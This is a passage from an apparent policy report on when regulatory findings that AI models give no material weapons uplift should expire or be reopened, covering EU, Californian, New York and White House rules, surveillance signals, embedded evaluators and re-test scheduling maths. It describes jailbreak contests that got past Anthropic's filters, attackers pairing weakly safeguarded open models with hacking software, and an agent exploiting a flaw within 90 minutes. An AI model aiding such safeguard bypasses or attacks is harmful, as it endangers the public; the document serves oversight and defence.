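None of these duties would directly reopen the January clearance. The yearly review covers the company's framework, not each model, and a prompting method discovered by outsiders is not a modification by the developer. SB 53 could still help indirectly. If a developer's framework promised to re-test old models every six months, failing to do so would break the law, and the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A company with a demanding policy therefore faces more legal risk than one that promised little. But a developer can change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

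New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version agreed with the governor dropped that ban, which was the provision that could most easily have ended permission to deploy a model.

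### The White House accord

Six American companies made further commitments on 29 September 2026 by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Hiscott and Hendrycks describe the commitments as voluntary in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026), and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that they centre on independent audits and internal controls.

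The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees meet by then to review compliance.

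These dates apply to setting up the system. Stan points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the published deadlines do not include one for repeating an audit. A company could hire its auditor on time and still have no finding a year later. If audits begin, regular ones could provide the outside check that most of the company policies lack, but only if auditors look at old models as well as new ones.

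### Whether a missed date ends the permission

The table compares the main rules. Google DeepMind's are close to OpenAI's, and New York's to California's.

| Rule | What starts a review | What the clock applies to | If the date passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Evidence that undermines the safety case; material changes to the model | The Model Report: six months, for the most capable models | The developer may face a fine; the model can stay on sale unless someone acts |
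| AI Act, Article 44 | A failure to meet the requirements; a substantial modification | The certificate: four or five years | The certificate lapses |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A significantly more capable model | The risk report: three to six months | No set consequence |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new model; a significant change in how the company offers it | No fixed clock on each model's assessment | Not applicable |
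| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model | The company's framework: one year; internal-risk summaries: three months | A possible civil penalty |
| White House accord | No published trigger | Hiring auditors and setting up controls | No set consequence |

The deadlines for general-purpose models apply to reports and company procedures, and a developer does not lose permission to offer a model just because a deadline passes. Article 44 is the clear exception, but it covers different products. For general-purpose models, the EU Code comes closest to making permission expire, because a developer cannot release a significant change until it has finished the reassessment. The old version can stay on sale.

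The Code can also require a developer to withdraw a model. Under Measure 4.2, developers may offer a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably soon become so, the developer must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, then add safeguards and assess it again. This duty applies only once the developer has reached a conclusion about the risk, so delaying the assessment postpones the duty.

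The more natural reading of the rules is that a model can stay available while the developer reviews its risk assessment, unless the developer already has reason to think the risk unacceptable. A strict lawyer might object that a determination based on discredited evidence does not count as a determination, so the developer should withdraw the model as soon as the evidence fails, which would make every reopening trigger an automatic suspension. But Measure 7.6 gives developers a reasonable time to update their reports, which would make little sense if they had to stop offering the model first.

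Under the AI Act, the Commission can on its own initiative request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since August 2026. To use them well, the Commission needs to know when an old assessment no longer holds, but much of its information comes from the developer's own reports.

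## What evidence could reopen an uplift finding

An authority that can withdraw an AI model still has to learn when the finding that cleared the model no longer holds. Medicines regulators learn of harm mainly from reports by doctors, patients and companies. Someone who used an AI model to make a weapon would hide it, and attacks with such weapons are so rare that an authority might wait decades for a case to study. It would have to rely on signals that appear before an attack.

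### How little a quiet year proves

Suppose an event has probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent occasions. The chance of seeing no events is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that would still give a clean record 5% of the time, solve

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under what statisticians call the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on an event's rate is about $3/n$ after $n$ occasions without the event. If the event never occurs in a drug trial of 3,000 people, the bound is about one in 1,000.

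The same reasoning applies to time. One year without an attack puts an upper bound of three attacks a year on the rate. Ten years without an attack lower that bound to about one every three years, and it would take 300 such years to show that the rate was below one a century.

Counting users instead of years makes the risk look misleadingly low. A model with 30 million users and no known attack seems to have an upper bound on risk of one in 10 million per user, but almost none of those people wanted a weapon, so they didn't test whether the model would help with one. If 20 of them seriously tried, the bound is 15% per attempt, and nobody knows whether the true number was two, 20 or 200. A successful attack would be hard to miss, but a failed attempt or a hidden stockpile could stay secret. If the authorities notice only a tenth of events, the bound is ten times higher.

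A year without an attack is also only weak evidence against uplift. Suppose attacks happen on average once in 50 years without uplift and once in ten years with it, and an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a model gives uplift. After one year without an attack, the official should lower that probability to 48%, and after ten such years to 31%. An attack in the first year would raise it to 83%, but by then people would have been hurt.

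The rule is more useful when evaluators create the opportunities themselves. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a contest in which Anthropic paid people to get past a set of filters. None of the 183 participants found a single method that worked on every forbidden question, which puts an upper bound of about 1.6% on each person's chance of success. Anthropic then put a revised version online for a week in February 2025. Of the 339 people who tried it, four got through every level, one of them with a single method. If even one of the four published a method, attackers could use it. The two versions differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a success rate of about 1% is consistent with finding no successes among the first 183 people.

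### Signals short of an attack

The table compares the main kinds of evidence that could reopen a finding. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Signal | Speed | False alarms | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse in usage records | Hours to days | Very many | The developer |
| Bug bounties | Days to weeks | Few about safeguards, more about uplift | The finder, then the developer |
| New elicitation results | Weeks to months | Some, since a benchmark gain may not carry over to real weapons work | Researchers, or attackers who keep quiet |
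| Scheduled re-tests | Up to the full interval between tests | Few, if the test is large enough | The evaluator and whoever commissioned the test |
| Threat intelligence | Weeks to years | Hard for outsiders to judge | Spy agencies and security companies |
| Incident reports | After the harm | Many, when used to blame a particular model | Victims, then regulators |

Developers can scan usage records almost immediately, but when attackers are rare, even a good scanner mostly flags innocent people. Suppose ten of a million users are planning an attack, and the scanner catches nine of them while wrongly flagging one innocent user in 1,000. It flags about 1,009 people, of whom fewer than 1% are attackers. Someone then has to read the flagged conversations, including the model's answers, to judge whether the model gave any uplift.

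A *bug bounty* pays outsiders to find ways past a model's safeguards. A successful bypass is easy to confirm, but it should reopen a clearance only if the clearance relied on those safeguards.

New elicitation results are probably the best trigger for reopening a finding, because they concern models already in use and other researchers can repeat them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. In one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. A clearance based on the 5% figure would have been wrong because that figure greatly understated what the model could do.

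Scheduled re-tests are slow and expensive, but they happen even if nobody suspects a problem. Their false alarms come mostly from chance. If an authority re-tests 20 harmless models at the 5% significance level, it has a 64% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. Government tests can also prompt general warnings. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations on 1 December 2026 to reassess their risk because two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test. The warning did not depend on anyone having used those models in an attack.

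Threat intelligence can reveal an attacker's plans before an attack, but other governments may have to take it on trust. The NCSC's assessments, such as *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, draw partly on classified material. Under an international ban, a state accused of leaving a dangerous model on sale could reasonably ask for evidence that the accuser might have good reason to withhold.

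### Cyber incidents: plenty of data, unclear causes

Cyberattacks happen every day, so an authority can at least count them. Japanese companies must report a leak of personal data to the country's privacy regulator within three to five days of discovering it. The regulator received 303 reports of unauthorised access in September, about ten a day, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that it received 830 in the first 16 days of October, about 52 a day. The figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total is probably higher. Chance cannot explain a fivefold increase, and the regulator saw it within weeks.

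But the count does not show the cause. Nippon.com says only that many of the breaches "are thought to" involve AI, and it notes that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many customers, each of which may file a report. *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) describes a private-sector survey, published in December, that found a surge in breaches through outside suppliers such as email distribution platforms. If one break-in at a supplier produces 50 reports, one attack is counted 50 times. The October jump could therefore reflect better AI, break-ins at a few suppliers, or both.

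The NCSC was more definite about AI, reporting on 24 November "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking software, originally built for authorised security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Three weeks earlier, officials had acknowledged that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements may not measure quite the same thing, but if they do, the rise went unrecognised for about two months, even in a field with daily incidents and a specialist agency watching.

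The NCSC also said that the attackers were using known weaknesses and tools already available to them. Yet it credited the automated software with "an uplift in capability", because it works faster, searches more thoroughly and costs little to run. Whether that counts as material uplift depends on how the finding is worded. A clearance based on whether a model enables previously impossible attacks would still hold, while one based on how much damage a person can do on a given budget might not.

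To reopen the finding on one particular model, an investigator would have to show that the attacker used AI, that it was this model, and that the attack would have been harder without it. Each step is difficult. The attacker may have switched models halfway through. If the attacker used illegally resold access, the developer's records would show it under somebody else's account. Analysts used to recognise hacking groups by their tools, but some groups now use new software built for each attack, according to Johnson (2026), *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

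Investigators sometimes learn a great deal about an attack. Johnson quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike on one against a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions, and the agent found and used a weakness within 90 minutes. Loui says many groups use older open models with weak safeguards and make up for the models' age with good supporting software. That software makes it harder to tell how much of the uplift came from the model.

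Cyber incidents are therefore better suited to reopening many findings at once. If a national agency reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, an authority could order quick re-tests of every cleared model above a certain level of hacking ability, without needing to know which model was responsible. European regulators similarly reviewed a whole class of blood-pressure drugs over nitrosamines.

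### Biological and nuclear uplift: almost no data

No regulator could graph biological attacks month by month, and even a single attack can take years to explain. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect. A National Academies committee concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. An investigation that also had to establish what an AI model contributed would be even harder.

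Recovered conversations between an attacker and a model would help, but might not establish whether the model provided uplift. Police said that a man who blew up a vehicle in Las Vegas on New Year's Day 2025 had used ChatGPT in his planning. OpenAI replied that the model had given him information already available on the internet. Both statements can be true, and an uplift finding depends on whether the information was already available.

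For nuclear weapons, the lack of attacks is even weaker evidence. A group that wanted a bomb would need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which states guard closely. A long period without nuclear terrorism mostly shows that this material is well guarded, and the record would be the same whether or not a model could help design a bomb.

Authorities would do better to look for near misses than for attacks, such as a suspicious order that a DNA supplier refuses, an attempted theft of radioactive material, or an arrest in which police recover the suspect's conversations with a model. Near misses are more common than attacks but still too rare for statistics, so investigators would have to study each one. For biological and nuclear uplift, most of the evidence for reopening a finding will have to come from re-tests and new elicitation results.

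### Reasons not to look

A developer that searches its records thoroughly will find more misuse than a careless competitor and may look more dangerous. If each discovery can trigger an expensive re-test or a restriction, the developer has a reason to search less. Drug companies have the same incentive, but doctors and patients can report problems directly to the regulator, whereas only the developer can see most of what people ask its models. An authority could reduce the problem by requiring a minimum amount of searching and punishing concealment rather than discovery.

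Governments have their own reasons to ignore evidence against a clearance. A state that reopens one may have to admit that it has been permitting something it promised to ban, and may damage one of its most valuable companies. Its intelligence agencies might also prefer to keep a model's abilities secret, to protect a source or because they want to use them. Other parties to a ban would therefore need the right to demand a re-test without the consent of the developer's home state.

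### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders who work inside an AI company can check what it finds or fails to look for. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions. Anthropic says it can't publish all the evidence because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

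In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic allowed METR to disclose this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the company's internal report for their earlier, lighter review of a different risk, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but made no redactions. Evaluators with deeper access see more confidential information, so readers may have to take more of their conclusions on trust.

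The access still produced a useful second opinion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A similar outside opinion about weapons uplift would be a strong reason to reopen a clearance, but METR's review came 113 days after the date the risk report described.

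OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months and may publicly explain the limits of its work, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but makes the same complaint.

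OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements with outside evaluators are voluntary. OpenAI's pilots focus on safeguards, monitoring and whether models behave as intended. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, whose expertise is closer to weapons uplift. A visit of six weeks or four months could end long before a clearance goes out of date. For a ban, evaluators would need lasting access to usage records and the right to send the authority an unredacted report, even if the public saw a shorter version.

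### Monitoring modelled on drug regulation

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on the FDA's methods in *Safe before sale* (2023). It recommended evaluating AI models throughout their lives, giving regulators direct access to safety evidence, and charging industry compulsory fees to fund independent scrutiny. Those fees would avoid the arrangement in medical devices, where the manufacturer chooses and pays its assessor.

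*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes linking data on where companies have built a model into their products, how people use those products, and what incidents follow. Linking these data would give regulators a count of users, which drug-reaction databases lack. It should work well for common harms such as bad medical advice. But a careful attacker would leave little trace in any of the data, and linking them would expose many innocent people's conversations to more scrutiny.

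Carpenter and Ezell (2024) are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?*, arguing that drug-style approval fits frontier AI poorly because regulators cannot easily define the product, estimate the harms or assign responsibility among the many companies involved. Risks may also spread from one system to another. Their objections apply mainly to a simple copy of the FDA, and they favour experimenting with different rules. Post-market surveillance avoids some of these problems because it can begin before regulators have agreed on how to approve a model, but it still needs a clear record of which system it covers.

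*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three measures borrowed from computer security: a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and a way to send reports to every developer affected, because a method that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others. Such reporting suits weapons uplift better than waiting for injuries, provided only vetted people can read the most dangerous reports.

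Barnett and Thiergart's deeper objection is that a test that fails to find an ability is weak evidence that the ability is absent, so repeated testing cannot turn a clearance into a guarantee. They accept that evaluators could in principle assess misuse by people, if the evaluators were better than attackers at drawing out what a model can do. Evaluators can gain that advantage by testing versions without safeguards and retraining them for dangerous tasks, but the advantage lasts only while attackers can't do the same.

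### Models that nobody can recall

Attackers can do the same with an open-weight model, and its developer has no usage records that would reveal them. The NCSC and CrowdStrike both describe attackers using open models, which suggests that the models hardest to monitor are already among the most useful to criminals.

Open-weight models have one advantage for post-market surveillance. Anyone can re-test the original parameters years later, even if the developer has shut down or refuses to cooperate. Independent researchers can therefore produce elicitation results that they couldn't get from a closed-weight model its developer had retired.

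After a new finding, an authority could order websites and cloud companies to stop distributing the model, ask DNA suppliers to screen orders more strictly, and refuse to clear a similar successor, but people who had already downloaded the model would keep it. The clearance before release therefore has to allow for several years of better prompting, tools and retraining.

A confirmed theft of a commercial model's parameters should immediately reopen any clearance that relied on filters, access rules or monitoring, because the thief's copy has none of them.

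## Calculating how long a finding should last

How long a clearance should last depends on how quickly clearances become false, how quickly anyone notices, and how much a re-test costs. Nobody has measured the first two for weapons uplift, so these calculations use illustrative rates. They show how the answer changes with the inputs but don't establish what any country's rule should be.

### Clearances that nobody watches

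Suppose 1,000 clearances are all correct when issued, and each month about 4% of those still correct become false unnoticed. About 390 are false after a year, and about 920 after five years. Evaluators then re-test all of them and correct the records, and the process starts again.

In symbols, let $\lambda$ be the yearly rate at which a correct clearance turns false. At $\lambda = 0.5$ a clearance stays correct for two years on average. The chance that it is still correct after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the chance that it is false is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. If a re-test every $T$ years always restores a correct finding, the share of time that the clearance is false is the average of this chance over one term:

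$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right)dt = 1 - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the share is about 63% for a five-year term, 12% for six months and 3% for 47 days.

When $\lambda T$ is small, the share is roughly $\lambda T/2$, because a clearance that turns false during a term does so, on average, halfway through. This approximation gives 12.5% for a six-month term, close to the exact 11.5%, but an impossible 125% for a five-year term, so it works only for short terms.

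Engineers use the same calculation for safety equipment that can fail unnoticed, such as a valve that has to work only in an emergency. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* derives it on the assumption that each test leaves the equipment as good as new. Cho and Garcia-Molina's *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness* reaches the same formula for a search engine's stored copies of web pages, and finds that keeping 80% of the copies current requires checking pages about twice as often as they change. For clearances with $\lambda = 0.5$, that would mean a re-test about every 11 months.

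### Adding surveillance

Now suppose that surveillance detects false clearances at a yearly rate $\delta$, so that detection takes $1/\delta$ years on average. The authority re-tests as soon as surveillance detects a false clearance or the term ends, whichever comes first. Each re-test starts a new term with a correct finding.

The expected time in each cycle during which the clearance is correct is

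$$A = \int_0^T e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda}.$$

For the clearance to be false and unnoticed at time $t$, it must have turned false at some earlier time $s$, and surveillance must have missed it for the remaining $t - s$ years. Adding up over every possible $s$ gives

$$\int_0^t \lambda e^{-\lambda s}\, e^{-\delta (t-s)}\,ds = \frac{\lambda}{\delta - \lambda}\left(e^{-\lambda t} - e^{-\delta t}\right).$$

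The expected false time in a cycle is the integral of this over the whole term:

$$F = \frac{\lambda}{\delta - \lambda}\left(\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda} - \frac{1 - e^{-\delta T}}{\delta}\right).$$

The clearance is false for a share $F/(A+F)$ of the time. If detection takes a month ($\delta = 12$) and the term is five years, $A$ is 1.836 years and $F$ is 0.076 years, so the share is 4.0%. The table gives results for other cases, all with $\lambda = 0.5$.

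| Average time to detection | 47-day term | Six-month term | Five-year term | No end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| One year | 3% | 10% | 31% | 33% |
| Ten years | 3% | 11% | 59% | 83% |
| Never | 3% | 12% | 63% | 100% |

Expiry matters most when detection is slow. If surveillance finds false clearances within a month, cutting the term from five years to six months barely changes the false share. If detection takes ten years, the same cut reduces the false share from 59% to 11%. Biological uplift probably belongs near the bottom of the table, because attacks are rare and hidden.

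As $T$ grows without limit, the share approaches $\lambda/(\lambda+\delta)$, which gives the last column. In *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, a lecture for engineers at MIT, Golay (2005) gives the equivalent result for equipment under constant monitoring, with the repair rate in place of $\delta$.

The calculation assumes that whenever a clearance turns false, a new one replaces it and can turn false too. This fits cases where the developer tightens the safeguards and gets the product cleared again. If the authority instead records that the AI model gives uplift and keeps it out of use, that finding may stay correct for a long time, and the actual share would be lower than calculated.

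It also assumes that surveillance either notices a problem or doesn't, but real signals are often ambiguous. Search engines face this too, because some websites send unreliable hints that a page has changed. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) notes that, with such hints, checking each page at a fixed rate is no longer the best schedule. An authority could likewise re-test earlier after a weak signal, without treating the signal as proof.

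### The cheapest term

Let $C$ be the cost of a re-test and $H$ the expected loss for each year that a false clearance stands. Without surveillance, and for small $\lambda T$, the yearly cost is roughly

$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{H\lambda T}{2}.$$

Lengthening the term reduces the first part and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative is zero, so $C/T^2 = H\lambda/2$ and

$$T^* \approx \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\lambda H}}.$$

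Suppose a re-test costs \$2 million, about what the Active Site trial cost, and $\lambda$ is again 0.5. A false clearance adds a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that does \$1 trillion of damage, so $H$ is \$100 million. Then

$$T^* \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 2}{0.5 \times 100}} \approx 0.28 \text{ years},$$

or about 103 days. (Without the approximation it is 108.) Re-tests and expected losses then cost about \$7 million a year each. A six-month term would cost about \$15.5 million a year in total, only slightly more than the best term, while a one-year term would cost \$23 million and a five-year term \$64 million. An authority therefore doesn't need the exact optimum, but it does need to be in the right region.

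The weakest input is $H$, which could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. Because the formula takes a square root, $T^*$ would then be wrong by a factor of ten. If $H$ were \$10 billion, the best term would be ten days, much less than a laboratory trial takes, and the authority would have to rely on cheaper tests or restrict access. If $H$ were only \$1 million, the formula would give nearly three years, but it relies on $\lambda T$ being small, which would no longer be true. Under the full expression, no re-test would be worth its cost, because a re-test adds at most $1/\lambda$ years of correctness on average, here two years worth \$1 million each. In general, re-testing on a schedule is worthwhile only if $C$ is less than $H/\lambda$.

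Golay derives the same square-root formula for standby equipment, measuring the burden of a test in hours out of service. With about 26 hours lost per test and one failure per 10,000 hours, the best interval between tests is 716 hours, or about a month. This version would suit an authority that suspended access to an AI model during each re-test. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* also offers a schedule that limits the worst-case loss when the probability of failure is unknown.

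If surveillance is fast, a short expiry term can cost more than it saves. With $H$ at \$100 million, shortening the term from five years to six months adds \$3 million to \$4 million a year in re-testing costs. The shorter term prevents about \$47 million a year in expected losses if detection takes ten years, but less than \$1 million a year if detection takes a month.

### Re-tests that miss

The calculation so far assumes that every re-test gives the right answer. If the six-monthly re-tests were independent and each had only a 36% chance of exposing a false clearance, the clearance would be false 36% of the time instead of 12%. (The two 36% figures match by coincidence.) The Active Site trial had about a 36% chance of detecting doubled odds of success. Larger or repeated trials would help.

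Repeating a test doesn't help if it never measures the ability that has changed. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024), guidance from an industry group for safety engineers, uses the term *residual failures* for faults that build up over the equipment's working life because periodic tests never reveal them. Suppose a fifth of the ageing is of this type, a rate of 0.1 a year. After five years of six-monthly re-tests, 39% of clearances would be false for a reason that none of the ten re-tests could detect. At least some re-tests should therefore use new methods.

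Tests can also stop being useful. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found that nearly half were *saturated*, meaning the best models scored so close together near the top that the test could not reliably separate them. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated. Having experts select the content helped. Keeping the test data private made little difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. A saturated benchmark is especially bad for clearing a new AI model by comparison with an old one, because the new model may be much more capable and still get almost the same score.

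Testing must also extend above the danger threshold rather than concentrate just below it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled an AI system whose danger rises from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5. In one scenario with fairly weak but even testing, evaluators had just under a 10% chance of never noticing that the system had crossed the threshold. When testing became much weaker above level 6, that chance rose to 40%. These numbers are illustrative too.

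### Ageing in jumps

A constant $\lambda$ means that a clearance is equally likely to turn false on any day. That may be reasonable for gradual improvements in prompting, but an update can change an AI model overnight. If a clearance could turn false only at an update, and there were four updates a year, each would need about a 12% chance of making it false to match $\lambda = 0.5$.

An authority that re-tests every three months could then get very different results for the same money, depending on when it tests. If it tests each update before release, no false clearance takes effect. If it tests just before the next update, a bad update stays in use for a whole quarter, and the clearance is false 12% of the time. If it tests at random points in the quarter, the clearance is false about 6% of the time. Re-tests should therefore be tied to updates where possible, with a calendar date to catch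 gradual changes.

A rule that depends on someone noticing a jump is riskier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's policy for this, arguing that a jump may be too large for the safeguards by the time anyone notices it. The review favours frequent testing at a steady pace.

One discovery, such as a prompting method that works on every developer's models, can also make many clearances false at once. Staggering the re-test dates helps the authority find such a problem sooner. If six similar models have six-month terms and the authority re-tests one each month, it will find a shared problem after about two weeks on average, compared with three months if it re-tests all six together. The 61508 Association recommends that whenever a staggered test finds a fault, the other units be checked immediately in case they share it.

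### Queues for evaluators

Forty cleared models with six-month terms need 80 re-tests a year. If evaluators can do only 60, each model will be re-tested every eight months instead. If clearances stay valid in the meantime, the share that are false rises from 12% to 15%. Triggered re-tests make the delays worse because they arrive without warning. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and one evaluation team, the average wait equals the length of one test if the team is busy half the time, and nine times that length if it is busy 90% of the time. A system that reopens findings when new evidence appears therefore needs evaluators with spare capacity.

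There are no public figures on queues for AI evaluators, but experience in medicine suggests they could cause long delays. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* describes a programme that began with a backlog. When it checked its first 24 reviews, their literature searches were already 11 to 62 months old.

When evaluators can't keep up, someone has to decide which models to re-test. Cho and Garcia-Molina studied this problem for search engines and found that checking web pages in proportion to how often they change is always worse than checking them all equally often. In their example, five pages changed between one and five times a day, and the search engine could make five checks a day. The best schedule never checked the fastest-changing page, because a new copy went out of date almost at once. A search engine can accept one stale page, but a state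 enforcing a ban should not leave a fast-changing model on sale untested. The state could restrict that model and use the tests on others.

Delay after a failed re-test has a similar effect. If a clearance stays in force for three months while officials decide what to do, the false share under a six-month term rises from 12% to about 20%. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that repair time can be ignored if the plant is in a safe state during the repair. The equivalent for an AI model is restricting access as soon as the re-test fails.

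### How medicine measured ageing

Researchers have measured $\lambda$ for another type of finding, the *systematic review*, which collects and analyses all the relevant studies on a medical question. Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005 and looked for the first evidence important enough to justify an update, such as a change in statistical significance, a change of at least 50% in effect size, or a newly reported harm.

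The researchers found such evidence for 57 of the reviews. For the other 43, nobody knows how long the conclusions would have lasted. *Survival analysis*, which statisticians developed to study how long patients live, counts each of these 43 reviews as having lasted at least as long as the researchers followed it. Leaving them out would make reviews seem to go out of date faster than they do.

The median survival was 5.5 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6 to 7.6. At a constant rate, half of all findings have failed when $e^{-\lambda t} = 0.5$, so

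$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 2}{5.5} \approx 0.13 \text{ a year}.$$

That rate predicts that 12% of reviews would need updating within a year and 22% within two. The actual figures were 15% and 23%, so the constant rate fits fairly well after two years but is too low at first, probably because 7% of the reviews were already out of date on publication. Uplift findings need the same correction. If a share $q$ of clearances is false on the day of issue, and a re-test using the same method cannot reveal the error, the false share becomes $q$ plus $(1-q)$ times the earlier result.

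How long a finding lasts also depends on the date from which it is counted. Only 4% of reviews needed updating within a year of the end of their literature search, compared with 15% within a year of publication. The lifespan of an uplift finding should be counted from the end of testing.

The medical rate should not be applied to AI, because rates vary even within medicine. Reviews of heart treatments went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of other reviews, and *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites a median of just under three years for fast-moving fields. Cyber, biological and nuclear findings would each need their own estimate, as would findings about novices and findings about experts.

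The estimate also depends on what counts as a change. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* examined reviews published in 2010 by Cochrane, a network that produces and maintains them. Of the 204 that were later updated and had pooled results for their main outcome, eight (4%) changed their conclusion. A changed conclusion is a stricter standard than the one Shojania and colleagues used, and more than half of the updates had no new trials to add to the main result. For a weapons ban, the change that counts should be the one that alters a state's duty, from "no material uplift" to "material uplift". The authority should define that change before re-testing begins.

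### The records that AI re-tests would need

A re-test shows that a clearance has turned false, but not when. If $n$ clearances all get an equally reliable re-test after $T$ years and $k$ prove false, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{\ln(1 - k/n)}{T}.$$

Suppose six of 40 clearances have failed after six months. The estimated failure rate is 0.33 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.71. With the costs in the earlier example, the best term could be anywhere from three to seven months, which is precise enough to rule out five years. Narrowing the interval to within about 20% either way would take roughly 100 false clearances, which would be a bad outcome in itself.

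AI studies rarely record enough for even a rough estimate of how long their findings will last. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) checked 40 AI studies and found that only seven identified the exact version tested and only three clearly repeated any of their work on a newer model. The sample was not random, and Iacono did not estimate how quickly findings age. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras, 2026), a much larger audit, found that only 21% of full articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on, which anyone repeating the test would need to know.

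A useful register of uplift findings would include:

- the exact version, tools and safeguards, and the wording of the clearance;
- the date testing ended, and the test's chance of detecting material uplift;
- every re-test, including those that confirmed the clearance, and whether a date or a signal prompted it;
- for each false clearance, whether it was false from the start, and otherwise what made it false and when;
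- the date and reason if the authority stopped following a model.

The last item matters because developers retire old models. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counts papers published after the model they used became unavailable. If developers retired their riskiest models first, the remaining ones would make clearances look more durable than they are. Developers could prevent this by keeping retired versions available to evaluators.

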